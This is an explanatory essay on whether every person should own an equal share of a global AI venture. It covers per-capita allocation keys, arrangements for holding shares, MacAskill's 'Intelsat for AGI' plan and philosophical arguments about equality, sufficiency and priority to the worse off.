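# Equal per-person ownership of a global AI venture

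## What does it mean for every person to own an equal share of a global AI venture?

Equal per-person ownership of a global AI venture is the idea that every person should hold the same stake in the organisation that builds the most advanced AI, whatever their country, income or part in the work. Its supporters argue from moral equality, the principle that everyone's interests and status count the same. They usually have transformative AI in mind. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) use that term for AI that could bring a social transition as large as another industrial revolution, and they think it could make output rise sharply while wages collapse. Much of the world's income might then go to the AI's owners, and a share in it would be worth far more than a share in an ordinary company.

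The idea is part of a wider debate about international AI benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) defines this as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or broader societal benefits. Governments and companies can share the inputs of AI development (data, computing power, skilled people), access to finished systems, or money. For sharing money, the paper lists cash transfers, equity in AI companies and a global AI development fund. Per-person ownership also shares money, but it gives the recipient a firmer claim than a cash transfer, because a donor can stop a transfer while an owner has a right to part of any profits.

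Equal ownership is also more specific than most promises to share AI's benefits. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, lists "broadly distributed benefits" as the first principle in its charter, but the charter doesn't commit it to giving anyone a particular share. Wiaterek and Snoeij call both "sharing" and "benefits" vague and contested, because sharing can amount to dependency and the word "benefits" can hide where the profits came from. "Ownership" is a better word to argue about, although it also needs explaining.

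### The terms

A global AI venture is a jointly owned international project or company that develops advanced AI and earns returns from it. Equity means ownership shares in the venture. A share may carry a claim on profits, a vote on what the venture does, or both. Ordinary companies often issue shares that carry a claim on profits but no vote. A dividend is a regular payment out of the venture's returns. Someone who owns a share outright can receive dividends while they keep it and the sale price if they sell it.

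A trustee holds a share on behalf of the person it belongs to. Governments are the obvious candidates, but an international fund could also serve as trustee.

A venture's allocation key is the rule that sets each country's or person's share. It can be based on money invested, national income, use, or statehood alone, which gives every country an equal share. For example, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to very capable AI, members of Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that set up the global satellite communications network, put in capital and received returns on it, and their votes depended on how much they used the system. Population played no part in the allocation. A venture can also combine keys by setting aside part of its equity, called a tranche, and allocating it by a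 separate rule.

### The per-capita key

A per-capita key gives each country a share equal to its part of the counted population:

country's share = country's population ÷ total counted population

Every person then adds the same amount to their country's share. If all governments divided everything they received equally among their residents, each person would get the same amount, whatever their country.

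Population figures usually come from the UN Population Division, whose current official estimates are in *World Population Prospects 2024*. The statistics website Worldometer uses the UN estimates for its list of 2026 populations, and its percentages imply a world total of about 8.3 billion.

| Country | Population, 2026 | Share under a per-capita key |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,476,625,576 | 17.79% |
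| China | 1,412,914,089 | 17.02% |
| United States | 349,035,494 | 4.20% |
| Nigeria | 242,431,832 | 2.92% |
| Tuvalu | 9,362 | 0.00011% |

People in India and China would together own more than a third of the venture. People in the United States, which hosts many of the leading AI companies, would own about 4%. People in Tuvalu, a Pacific island state, would together own roughly a millionth, though each Tuvaluan would own as much as each Indian.

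The division is simple, but the population figures that go into it are less certain than their nine digits suggest. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 342.6 million Americans in July 2026, about 6.4 million fewer than Worldometer. Its world total is also lower, at 8.2 billion, so the American share is still about 4.2%. Worldometer lists Hong Kong and Macao separately from China, and Puerto Rico separately from the United States, so someone would have to decide which totals include those people. Adding Hong Kong and Macao to China's total would raise its share by about a tenth of a percentage point.

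Countries' shares also change over time. The 2025 table in *Projections by countries*, which the French demographic institute INED takes from the same UN revision, lists China at 1,416 million out of 8,232 million people, or 17.2%. Worldometer's figure for a year later is 17.02%. On an asset worth $10 trillion, that difference is about $18 billion. A venture would therefore need a base year, whose population figures it would use for the key regardless of later population changes.

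### Who holds the shares

An allocation key sets the size of each share but not who holds it. People use "an equal share for everyone" to describe three quite different arrangements, and an individual Nigerian or American would fare differently under each.

| Arrangement | Who has legal title | Who receives the money | Who votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population-weighted shares in government hands | Each state | The state, which may or may not pass it on | The government |
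| One global fund with equal dividends | The fund, as trustee | Every person, in equal payments | The fund's board or managers |
| Individual shares or accounts | Each person, perhaps through a custodian | The account holder | The account holder, if the shares carry votes |

If governments held shares in proportion to population, Nigeria's government would own 2.92% of the venture, and Nigerians themselves would own nothing unless Nigerian law gave them a claim. The government could send out cash, build hospitals, repay debt or keep the money. This arrangement equalises the average allocation per head between countries, which is weaker than giving each person an equal share. Its great advantage is that it is easy to administer, because the venture deals with fewer than two hundred governments and doesn't have to track who lives where.

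A global fund would hold all the shares and pay every person the same dividend. Each person would have a right to the payment but would own nothing they could sell, leave to their children or vote with. The fund would need a register of everyone on Earth and a way to pay them, including people without bank accounts or identity papers. It would also have to decide whether to pay a fixed list of people or everyone alive when each payment is made. Paying everyone alive would reduce each person's share of the payout as the population grows. The UN forecasts 10.3 billion people in the 2080s, about two billion more than now, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026), an Austrian newspaper report.

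Individual accounts come closest to the ordinary meaning of "own." Each person would hold title to their shares, collect the dividends, vote if the shares carried votes, and be able to sell unless the rules forbade it. A poor household with an urgent bill might well sell, and ownership that began equal could become concentrated among a small number of buyers. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would also make the account much like a claim on the global fund.

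These arrangements can be combined. A government could receive a population-weighted block of shares and open an account for each resident, and a global fund could let people instruct it how to vote. What a person would get depends on these details at least as much as on the allocation key, so "every person owns an equal share" is strictly true only of individual accounts. When governments hold the shares, the phrase describes the size of national allocations.

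### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill included a per-capita tranche in a detailed plan for a venture. The plan appears in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that ends with a draft treaty in plain English. MacAskill defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that humans can do, more cheaply than they can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI". Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the project's core idea as giving other countries meaningful influence over a fairly small number of decisions and letting the United States run things day to day.

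The United States gets 52% of the equity. The eight other founding members (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) share 15%. Founding members invest in proportion to their equity. Another 23% goes on sale in stages to non-founding members, who can be governments, companies or individuals, though only countries get votes. MacAskill reserves the remaining 10% for "all countries that are in good standing". He divides half of that equally among those countries and half in proportion to their populations.

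To be in good standing, a country must not have tried to train AI models above a set amount of computation without the project's permission, and must not have carried out cyberattacks or other aggression against members. In return, it receives its equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, trade in AI products, and a commitment that nobody will use the AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut other countries out of AI-related trade altogether.

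Feasibility explains most of these numbers. MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it dominates economically and politically, especially in AI, and because he thinks the most likely alternative is American domination without any partners. Five of the founders, including the United States, are in the Five Eyes alliance and already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are essential to the supply of advanced chips, which gives them bargaining power. Selling equity in stages would pay for successive training runs. He leaves China out of the founding group because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member.

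The reserved tranche also has a mainly strategic purpose. MacAskill wants outsiders to gain from the arrangement so that they have less reason to steal model weights (the files that contain a trained AI), spy, or race ahead with poor safety. He adds in a parenthesis that this is fairer and will improve people's lives. Because the 5% he shares out by population is more an inducement than an entitlement, it only modestly supports the claim that all people have a right to an equal stake. It does suggest that a plan built around American power can include some per-capita allocation.

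He admits that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that nothing better may be feasible if there is to be some meaningful international control over AGI, and that the alternative is one nation making every decision alone. By Worldometer's population figures, the nine founders have about 768 million people, 9% of humanity, and would hold 67% of the equity. The American stake would be more than twelve times its per-capita share, and the other founders' combined stake about three times theirs. However, the founders pay for their shares, while countries in the reserved tranche receive theirs as a benefit of good standing.

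Under this plan, governments would hold the shares, and the draft treaty does not require them to pay their residents anything. The treaty also ties votes to equity, but it lists influence over decisions among the benefits that members get and non-members in good standing do not. A non-member's reserved shares therefore seem to pay out without carrying a vote, though MacAskill does not say so explicitly. Countries with more than 1% of the investment get seats on the board of governors. Most decisions need only a simple majority of votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

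MacAskill calls the specifics of his proposal almost certainly off-base and says he does not currently plan to pursue the work further. The treaty he proposes would expire and be replaced by "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

### What the shares would be worth

Suppose the venture is worth $10 trillion, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic. Every result below is proportional to it. The reserved 10% is then worth $1 trillion, and the half of it allocated by population is worth $500 billion. Divided among 8.3 billion people, that is a one-time amount of about $60 each. If people kept their shares instead of selling them, and the venture paid out an assumed 4% of its value a year, each person would receive about $2.40 a year.

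If everyone owned an equal share of the whole venture, each share would be worth about $1,200, and the same 4% would pay about $48 a year. But full per-capita ownership leaves no equity for investors, so somebody would have to cover the costs without a return. MacAskill notes that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. That is around $120 for every person alive.

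The next table shows what five countries would receive, on the generous assumption that all 193 UN member states are in good standing and everyone in the world is counted.

| Country | Whole venture, per-capita key | 5% tranche by population | 5% tranche in equal parts per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $1.78 trillion | $89 billion | $2.6 billion |
| China | $1.70 trillion | $85 billion | $2.6 billion |
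| United States | $420 billion | $21 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Nigeria | $292 billion | $14.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Tuvalu | $11 million | $0.6 million | $2.6 billion |

The last column undoes much of the equality in the one before it. A payment of $2.6 billion is worth about $277,000 to each person in Tuvalu and $1.75 to each person in India. Only half of MacAskill's 10% is divided equally among people. With both halves, India would hold about 0.9% of the venture, compared with 17.8% if the whole venture were divided equally per person. India would have to buy more to reach the 1% of investment that brings a seat on the board.

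MacAskill also does not say whether the founding members, who have already bought 67% of the equity, share in the reserved tranche. "All countries that are in good standing" would seem to include them, but he defines good standing mostly in passages about non-members. If the founders are excluded, the $500 billion is split among about 7.5 billion people, or $66 each. If China also stayed outside and lost its good standing, the figure would be about $82. Including the founders would treat all participating peoples alike, while excluding them would make the tranche a payment to those who did not get to found the project.

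Two objections apply to this and many other per-capita schemes. First, if a state holds its residents' shares in trust, the government may keep the money, and most residents may receive none of it even if the shares are exactly equal. Second, allocating shares by population may favour countries simply for being large and, unless the base year is fixed, may reward governments whose populations grow at the expense of those whose populations shrink.

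## Does equal moral worth give everyone on Earth a claim to an equal share?

Very few philosophers today deny that all people have equal moral worth. Far fewer think that everyone should therefore receive an equal share of some particular thing. To get from equal worth to equal ownership of a global AI venture, a supporter needs something like this argument:

1. All people have equal moral worth.
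2. People who divide a good that nobody has a prior title to should divide it equally, unless someone shows a relevant reason to divide it otherwise.
3. Nobody has a prior title to the returns of a global AI venture.
4. Every human being has a claim to take part in the division.
5. Nobody can show a relevant reason for unequal shares.

Therefore, every human being should get an equal share of the venture's returns.

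The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must reject at least one of them. Some critics reject premise 2 because they think equal worth is compatible with many ways of dividing things. Libertarians reject premise 3 because they think builders and investors own what they produce. Philosophers who think distributive justice applies only within states reject premise 4. Premise 5 probably has the most opponents, including everyone who would give more to the poorest or to those who did the work.

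### Why divide equally?

Premise 2 is the presumption of equality, which philosophers usually introduce with the example of dividing a cake. In a radio interview, Berlin and Vaizey's *Equality, Liberty and Variety* (1974), the philosopher Isaiah Berlin imagined seven children and one cake. Most people think it natural to give each child a seventh. Berlin agreed, but he didn't think reason alone requires it. He pointed out that any rule treats everyone under it alike, even a rule that sends every red-haired man to prison. He thought people value equality for its own sake, as they value love or art.

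In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman imagines travellers on a spaceship who reach a new planet with a single resource, called manna. Each of them wants as much of it as possible. They may argue over how to divide it, but nobody may claim to be better than the others or to have a better idea of how to live. Under that rule it is hard to defend a demand for more than an equal share, while anyone who wants an equal share can say that she is at least as good as everyone else.

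The philosopher Stefan Gosepath, in *The Principles and the Presumption of Equality*, tries to justify what Berlin took as basic. He starts from the ideas that justice requires adequate and impartial consideration of everyone's claims, which rules out arbitrary treatment, and that a distribution is justified only if free and equal people could rationally agree to it. If nobody can give a good reason for some people getting more than others, those who get less have no reason to accept the distribution. The same problem arises if the good is handed out by lottery or left with whoever already has it. Gosepath concludes that, without a good reason for inequality, only equal division can be justified. He credits Ernst Tugendhat with one of the few earlier attempts at such an argument. Tugendhat holds that justifying a morality means justifying it to everyone, so the idea of justification already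 contains a kind of equality.

Stark's *The Presumption of Equality* (2018) examines several arguments for the presumption and finds most of them unsound. She points out that equal worth is compatible with a winner-take-all lottery, a system based on self-ownership, or one that gives people what they deserve. She also argues that if equal worth entails equal shares, then unequal shares are always unjust, and the "unless" in premise 2 must be dropped. If it doesn't, then equal shares have no special status as the starting point.

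Gosepath can answer part of this, because he relies on more than equal worth. He also requires every distribution to be justifiable to everyone, which rules out the lottery. But a libertarian will say that rightful owners don't owe everyone a justification for what they own. Gosepath himself writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) that no conception of just equality follows from moral equality. Likewise, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, getting from equal worth to equal distribution "requires a substantive argument". Premise 2 is a reasonable principle, but a person can reject it while accepting premise 1.

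The presumption of equality is also weaker than it first appears. Gosepath compares it to the presumption of innocence. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants unequal shares, and it decides the matter only when good reasons run out. If need, merit and similar criteria settled how everything should be divided, he says, the presumption would never take effect. Berlin's intuition about the cake also depends on knowing nothing about the seven people except their age and their fondness for cake. In the case of AI, people know much more, including who designed the chips, who put up the money and who is hungry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the reasons that philosophers usually accept for unequal economic shares: need, existing rights, special effort or service, efficiency, and compensation for discrimination. Someone could appeal to each of these in a dispute over AI's returns.

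### Who already owns the returns?

Robert Nozick made the best-known case against premise 3. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received in a voluntary transfer from someone entitled to it, even if the resulting distribution is unequal. He thought philosophers were wrong to treat wealth as if it were manna, because most things already have owners when they come into existence. On his view, the example of Ackerman's travellers therefore doesn't help much in deciding who should own a data centre.

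The builders and investors of an AI venture have several claims, and not all of them depend on Nozick. An engineer may say that she deserves a reward for her effort. An investor may say that he was promised a return, or that nobody will fund the next training run if the first investors get nothing. A company may bring chips or trained models that it already owns. Only the company is claiming something it owned before the venture began. The engineer and the investor are giving reasons for unequal shares, which a supporter of equality could accept under premise 2 while still dividing the remainder equally.

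In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue against the stronger idea that builders may keep everything. Libertarians usually argue from people's ownership of themselves to their ownership of things. But property in a thing obliges everyone else to leave it alone, and it's hard to explain how one person's labour or invention could create that duty unilaterally. It's harder still when many parties helped make the thing or others have independent claims to it. This is a good reply to a claim of exclusive benefit. It doesn't establish premise 3, because the builders may still have a partial title, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more than others.

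Even Nozick's libertarian theory supports some objections to a monopoly. He held that taking something out of common use must not leave others worse off, and he applied this to patents. An inventor takes nothing from people who would never have had the invention without him, but a patent makes later independent inventors worse off by blocking them from using what they invented. A treaty venture that stops everyone else from training frontier AI would deliberately block independent inventors in the same way. Nozick also argued that people who protect themselves by forbidding others to do something risky must compensate them for the disadvantage. By that argument, a venture that closed the field on safety grounds would owe compensation to those it shut out.

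Nozickian compensation for the ban would not give everyone an equal share, because it would depend on how much each country lost. A country with a serious AI industry would lose much more than one with no data centres, so China would probably receive far more per person than Nigeria.

### Sharing only what is left over

Many supporters of equal shares would concede most of this and claim only the windfall, meaning returns beyond what was needed to repay and motivate those who built and financed the venture. Premise 3 then becomes the weaker claim that nobody has a prior right to the windfall. Investors would get their money back with a fair profit, engineers would get good salaries, and everyone on Earth would divide the rest equally.

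It is hard to work out how much would be left to share after compensating investors, because that depends on how likely success seemed when they invested, and once the venture has succeeded they have an incentive to understate those odds. Suppose investors put $1 trillion into a venture that ends up worth $10 trillion. If success had been certain, then ignoring interest they would have needed $1 trillion back, and the remaining $9 trillion would come to about $1,080 for each of 8.3 billion people. If they had thought success only 50% likely, they would have needed $2 trillion to break even on average, leaving about $960 each. If they had thought it 10% likely, they would have needed all $10 trillion, leaving nothing to share.

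A venture can avoid most of this argument by writing a cap on investors' returns into its founding documents. Investors who accept the cap have agreed that anything above it isn't theirs, and a libertarian has no obvious grounds to object to a voluntary contract. The cap makes premise 3 true of the windfall, but it also means that the good everyone is to share exists only if the founders decide to create it. Without a cap, the windfall proposal doesn't answer Nozick, because someone entitled to an asset is entitled to all its gains, including those he didn't need as an incentive.

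Economists don't always mean the same thing by the shareable part. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable*, counts the capital income that AI generates after operating and compliance costs. That would include an ordinary return to investors, so it is larger than a windfall. Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to become before the public's part of this income could fund a transfer worth 11% of American GDP. If the public captures about 15% of the income, AI has to be roughly five to seven times as productive as today's automation on the tasks it can do. If the public captures 33%, the figure falls to about 3.2 times, and going from there to full nationalisation lowers it by much less. At least in this model of one country, a large dividend doesn't require taking everything from investors. But the model can't support premise 4 or 5, since Nayebi assumes that some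 gains should be shared and doesn't try to identify who should receive them.

### Common ownership of the Earth

An older way to defend premise 3 is to argue that humanity already owns something the venture uses. Thomas Paine argued in *Agrarian Justice* (1797) that the uncultivated earth was the common property of the human race. In his view, a farmer owned his improvements to the land but owed the community a ground-rent for the land itself. Paine wanted a national fund to pay everyone £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50.

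The philosopher Hillel Steiner extends this to the whole world. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994) and later work, he argues that each person has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. Those who hold territory would pay the value of their sites, excluding improvements, into a global fund on which everyone would have an equal claim. This is probably the closest philosophical precedent for a per-capita key, since it covers the whole world and gives everyone an equal share. Peter Vallentyne also combines self-ownership with common claims to natural resources, but he would use the payments to promote equal opportunity, so people with worse prospects would get more.

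The theory fits land and minerals well. Nobody made the oil under a field, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives oil as the most intuitive case for asking why the person who happens to find a resource should own it. Oil is also scarce, and once one country burns a barrel, nobody else can use it. By contrast, almost all of software's value is what Paine would have called improvement, and a company that trains a model on a public text leaves the text available to everyone else. A Paine-style rent on an AI venture would cover its land, its metals and perhaps some of its energy, but would leave most of the profits untouched.

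Steiner also denies that the dead have a right to decide who gets their property, so he treats their estates as unowned and adds them to the fund. Much of what AI systems learn from was written by people who are now dead. But unlike a house, a book's ideas can pass to everyone at once, so there is no need to divide them.

A radio licence is a better comparison than oil. A frequency is valuable to a broadcaster because the law keeps others off it, and governments often charge for that privilege. If the countries of the world agreed to let only one venture build frontier AI, that exclusive permission would be valuable for the same reason, and the countries would have created its value together. Plausibly, nobody has a prior claim to the part of the venture's returns that comes from the permission. That part would probably be less than the whole, because some of the profits would still come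 from good engineering, and it would exist only if other ventures were banned.

### Does the claim stop at borders?

Someone could accept everything so far and still say that only Americans, or only citizens of the founding countries, should share equally. The egalitarian philosopher John Rawls gave this view some support in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He allowed economic inequality within a society only if it benefited the worst off. But he thought that richer societies had a duty to help those too burdened to sustain decent institutions, and that this duty ended once those societies could sustain them. He imagined two countries that start equally wealthy. One industrialises and saves, and the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second.

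Rawls's example of a country that grows richer by industrialising while another prefers leisure is persuasive only for inequalities that people chose. The AI equivalent would be a country that spent decades building a chip industry while its neighbour did other things. But very few countries have missed out on frontier AI because their people preferred leisure, and a child born this year in a country without it made no such choice.

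Other philosophers have offered more specific reasons for limiting demands for equality to a single country. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), Thomas Nagel argues that these demands arise only between citizens of the same state. A state forces its laws on its citizens and also acts in their name, so in a sense they make the laws they must obey. That gives them a right to ask why the laws leave some of them poorer than others. Nagel thinks we owe foreigners basic humanitarian concern, but not equality. Michael Blake's *Distributive Justice, State Coercion, and Autonomy* (2001) relies on coercion alone. Coercion restricts people's autonomy, so a state has to justify its property and tax laws to everyone it coerces, including those who end up with least. David Miller, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), emphasises the ties between members of a nation and nations'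 responsibility for their own decisions. He defends a global minimum rather than global equality.

On the other side, Charles Beitz argued in the 1970s that international trade had already made the world the kind of cooperative scheme to which Rawls applied his principles of domestic justice. Thomas Pogge argues that rich countries help impose rules that keep others poor, such as letting whoever seizes power in a country sell its natural resources. Simon Caney's argument in *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005) doesn't depend on facts about trade. He argues that if it's unfair for people's prospects to depend on the class or ethnic group they were born into, it's also unfair for them to depend on nationality.

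Gosepath's reply is the most useful for premise 4 because it doesn't depend on settling this dispute. He argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that it may turn out that the people who produced a good should get priority, but that there is no reason to exclude foreigners before considering their claims. Production and citizenship then become possible reasons for unequal shares, which somebody has to defend under premise 5. A critic like Nagel would object that this assumes foreigners are owed such a justification, which he denies.

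Defenders of global justice also offer little support for the conclusion. Beitz would allow inequalities that help the world's worst off, Pogge is mainly concerned with severe poverty, and Caney wants people to have equal opportunities. None of them argues that basic justice requires sending the same payment to a banker in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi. They accept premise 4 and would generally reject premise 5.

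### What if a treaty bans everyone else?

A treaty venture might satisfy the conditions that Nagel and Blake set for equality. To stay in good standing under MacAskill's plan, a government would have to stop its companies and researchers from training large models without the project's permission. An engineer in Lagos would then face legal penalties for breaking a rule that came from a project in which the United States holds most of the votes. The rule would also help determine who gets rich from frontier AI.

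This looks much like the coercion that Blake says must be justified to each person. He could reply that the Nigerian government, not the project, is coercing the engineer. But a federal government is still responsible for its laws when local police enforce them, and the same should be true of the project. A stronger reply is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to build nuclear weapons, and hardly anyone infers that all people should have equal incomes, or even equal shares in the nuclear industry. But the nuclear powers don't hold their weapons to make a profit, whereas an AI venture would earn its returns in a market it had closed to others. That gives Blake a reason to ask how the venture divides those returns, but not to equalise anything else between countries.

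Nagel's condition is harder to meet. He thinks international bodies such as the World Trade Organization are bargains among governments and don't act in the name of individual people or ask for their allegiance. An AI project run by nine founding countries would be similar. A venture that claimed to build AI on behalf of humanity, with a share in every person's name, would come much closer to meeting the condition. In 2006, A. J. Julius objected that Nagel's theory would let a ruler escape the demands of equality by not pretending to represent the people he coerces. If the theory allows an openly self-interested monopoly to owe less than one that claims to serve everyone, that is a reason to prefer Blake's version.

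Even on Blake's version, the argument doesn't establish its conclusion. The claim would arise only after the ban took effect, so it couldn't explain why countries should found a venture on equal terms. It would be weakest for people in countries that refused to join, because Blake might see their exclusion from trade in AI products as economic pressure rather than law imposed on them. A demand for justification also isn't necessarily a demand for equal shares. The engineer in Lagos might accept protection from dangerous AI as a good reason for the ban and still ask why Americans should get 52% of the profits.

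### Five arguments for sharing advanced technology

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments that don't start from a presumption of equality. The arguments support what they call the Central Claim, that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. They mean technologies, such as advanced AI, that could transform many areas of life and create enormous value. A mere opportunity to benefit doesn't satisfy the claim.

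The first argument appeals to human rights. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and in practice people need technology for adequate food, health care and education. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that AI is yet necessary for most of these rights, but they think it could become so, and that people can have a claim to a technology if it is the best feasible way to fulfil a right. They also concede that the claim ends once a person's basic needs are met. The argument therefore supports some share for people whose rights are unfulfilled, but not an equal share or, in a richer world, a share for everybody.

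The argument from beneficence applies more widely. If people can do something extraordinarily good at little cost to themselves, they ought to do it, and one need not be a utilitarian to agree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond to the objection that AI is very expensive to build by measuring the cost against the potential gain, though they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost matters. The argument supports benefits for all, with no upper limit, but it is a bad argument for equal amounts, because money does more good for the poor. An equal share of a $10 trillion venture might pay $48 a year. That is more than two weeks' income for the one person in ten who lives on less than $3 a day, while most people in Switzerland wouldn't notice it.

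The argument from the circumstances of birth appeals to luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country, and neither child did anything to bring this about. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh infer that the fortunate should help to make the world fairer, and that access to technology is a powerful way to do it. They describe the argument as applying to everyone, but for many people it applies as a duty to give. The goal is to equalise life chances, and identical payments to people with very unequal chances would leave the absolute gap between them unchanged, so the argument supports larger shares for the unlucky.

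The argument from the "global tree of knowledge" comes closest to supporting equal shares. AI developers draw on centuries of mathematics and science and on the work of living people, including rare-earth miners, teachers, transport workers, and taxpayers who fund research. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that those who draw on this common effort should give something back to it. Nozick objected that people who passively receive a public good don't thereby owe anything for it, but AI companies use public knowledge actively and on an industrial scale. It is less clear that everyone contributes, since the Central Claim covers young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. The reply is that nobody can measure each person's contribution, so the best practical approach is to share the benefits with everyone. Gosepath's presumption would roughly apply here, because equal division is the default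 if no one can show who contributed more. However, some differences are easy to see. A leading machine-learning researcher has contributed more to AI than a fisherman has, and a principle that rewards contribution must account for this. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that major contributors may deserve more, and that people may still disagree about how much everyone is owed and whether to divide the dividend evenly.

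Finally, they argue from the injustice of global economic institutions. The world economy involves large-scale cooperation, coercive rules, and effects that people never agreed to, so it has to meet standards of justice. It currently fails even modest ones, and those who benefit from it or can improve it share a duty to do so. AI developers are in both groups. This argument uses considerations that Beitz and Pogge raised and has a similar result. A remedy for injustice should go mainly to those who suffered it, so the argument supports a share for the people whom global rules have harmed, with more for those harmed most.

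Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that in a world like ours, "something significant is owed to all", and that some people may be owed more than others. They reject only the view that the builders may keep the benefits to themselves, and they leave open how people should benefit. Cheap access through the market could be enough for some technologies, though they doubt that the market alone would be enough for advanced AI. They mention free models, public services and a trust for all living people as other possibilities. Someone could therefore accept all five of their arguments and still think that a good, free AI doctor in every village would do more to satisfy those arguments than shares would.

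## Should equal persons receive equal amounts, or should the poorest receive more?

People who agree that everyone on Earth has a claim to AI's returns can still disagree about whether a banker in Zurich and a farmer in Malawi should get the same amount. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a relevant distinction in a 1976 article on affirmative action for The New York Review of Books. He discussed Marco DeFunis, who sued after the University of Washington's law school rejected him, although it would have accepted a black applicant with his grades. DeFunis said this violated his right to equality, and Dworkin replied that people can mean two things by such a right.

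The right to equal treatment is a right to the same amount of something as everyone else, such as one vote in a democracy. The right to treatment as an equal is a right to the same concern and respect as everyone else. Dworkin imagined having two children with the same disease, which is killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of the drug. Tossing a coin to decide who gets it would give the children equal chances, but it wouldn't show equal concern. He concluded that treatment as an equal is the fundamental right, and that it requires equal treatment only in some circumstances.

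Moral equality requires treating people as equals, which does not always require giving them equal amounts. Supporters of equal per-person shares therefore have to show that money from AI should be distributed equally, like votes, rather than according to need, like medicine. That is difficult because how much money benefits someone depends heavily on how much they already have.

The Zurich banker might still feel that a smaller payment marks him as less important than the farmer. Dworkin answered that a feeling of insult doesn't make a policy unjust unless something is objectively wrong with it. As an example of a real wrong, he described a law school that picks a few middle-class students by lot and charges them double to pay for scholarships. The school could have raised the same money by charging everyone who could afford it a little more, so it has no excuse for singling those students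 out. A rule that pays less to everyone on a banker's income singles nobody out, and giving the poor more of a fixed sum means giving someone else less.

Dworkin later argued, in *What is Equality?* (1981), that treating people as equals means giving them equal resources, with compensation for handicaps. By resources he meant everything a person has, so a flat share does not meet his standard when people start out unequal. If the banker and the farmer each receive $48, their resources remain almost as unequal as before.

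### Enough for everyone, or more for the worse off?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that the goal should be for everyone to have enough, rather than equal amounts, a view now called sufficiency. Suppose ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive, and there are forty units. If each person gets four units, all ten will die, but unequal shares could save eight. A dividend of $48 a year might have a similar problem if it is too small to pay for an operation or a year at school.

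It is hard to say how much is enough, and the sufficiency view gives no guidance on what to do with the money left over once everyone has enough. If AI made everyone in the world comfortable, Frankfurt would not object to its owners keeping the rest. Someone could therefore combine sufficiency with equality by bringing everyone up to a minimum and then dividing what remains equally.

Derek Parfit described another rival, the Priority View, which holds that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Unlike a belief in equality, it doesn't depend on people's relative position. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it hard to breathe, but not because other people are lower down. In the same way, the farmer's poverty would matter just as much if there were no bankers. If inequality is bad in itself, a disaster that wiped out the banker's savings and helped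 nobody would be an improvement in one respect. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection, and the Priority View avoids it. The view also applies across borders, whether or not the world is a single society.

A rule that gives more to the poorest needs to specify whether that means those who are poorest now or those who have had the poorest lives. A programmer in Seattle who loses her job to AI may earn nothing this year while a farmer in Malawi earns a little, but she has been far better off over her life as a whole.

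Moral equality doesn't require equal shares, Frankfurt's view, or Parfit's view. Arneson (2014) treats equal dignity and priority to the worse off as separate claims, and someone can accept the first without the second.

### Pogge's dividend for the poor

Thomas Pogge's proposal is the most useful comparison for an AI venture because he starts from ownership but rejects an even split. Pogge proposes a Global Resources Dividend in *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*. Countries would keep control of their oil, metals and other natural resources but pay a small part of the value of whatever they used or sold into a common fund. He calls the payment a dividend because he thinks the global poor own an inalienable stake in all limited resources. He compares it to preferred stock, which entitles its holder to part of the proceeds but not to a say in running the company.

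The fund would spend its money on ensuring that everyone can meet their basic needs with dignity. Beyond food and medicine, Pogge wants people to be able to read, learn a profession, escape bondage and enforce their legal rights. When he proposed the dividend, it would have raised about $300 billion a year, roughly 1% of the world's product, and he thought this could end severe poverty within one or two decades. A $10 trillion AI venture that paid out 4% a year would distribute $400 billion, which is in the same range after adjusting for inflation.

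Pogge would spend the money on the poor because they are otherwise excluded from the benefits of natural resources, which rich people already enjoy. The same could be true of AI. A banker may own shares in chip companies through his pension, and his firm may use AI to cut its costs. If so, he has already received part of the benefit before the venture pays anyone. This is a good reason for unequal payments even if everyone has an equal stake, though it is weaker if cheap AI products also reach the poor.

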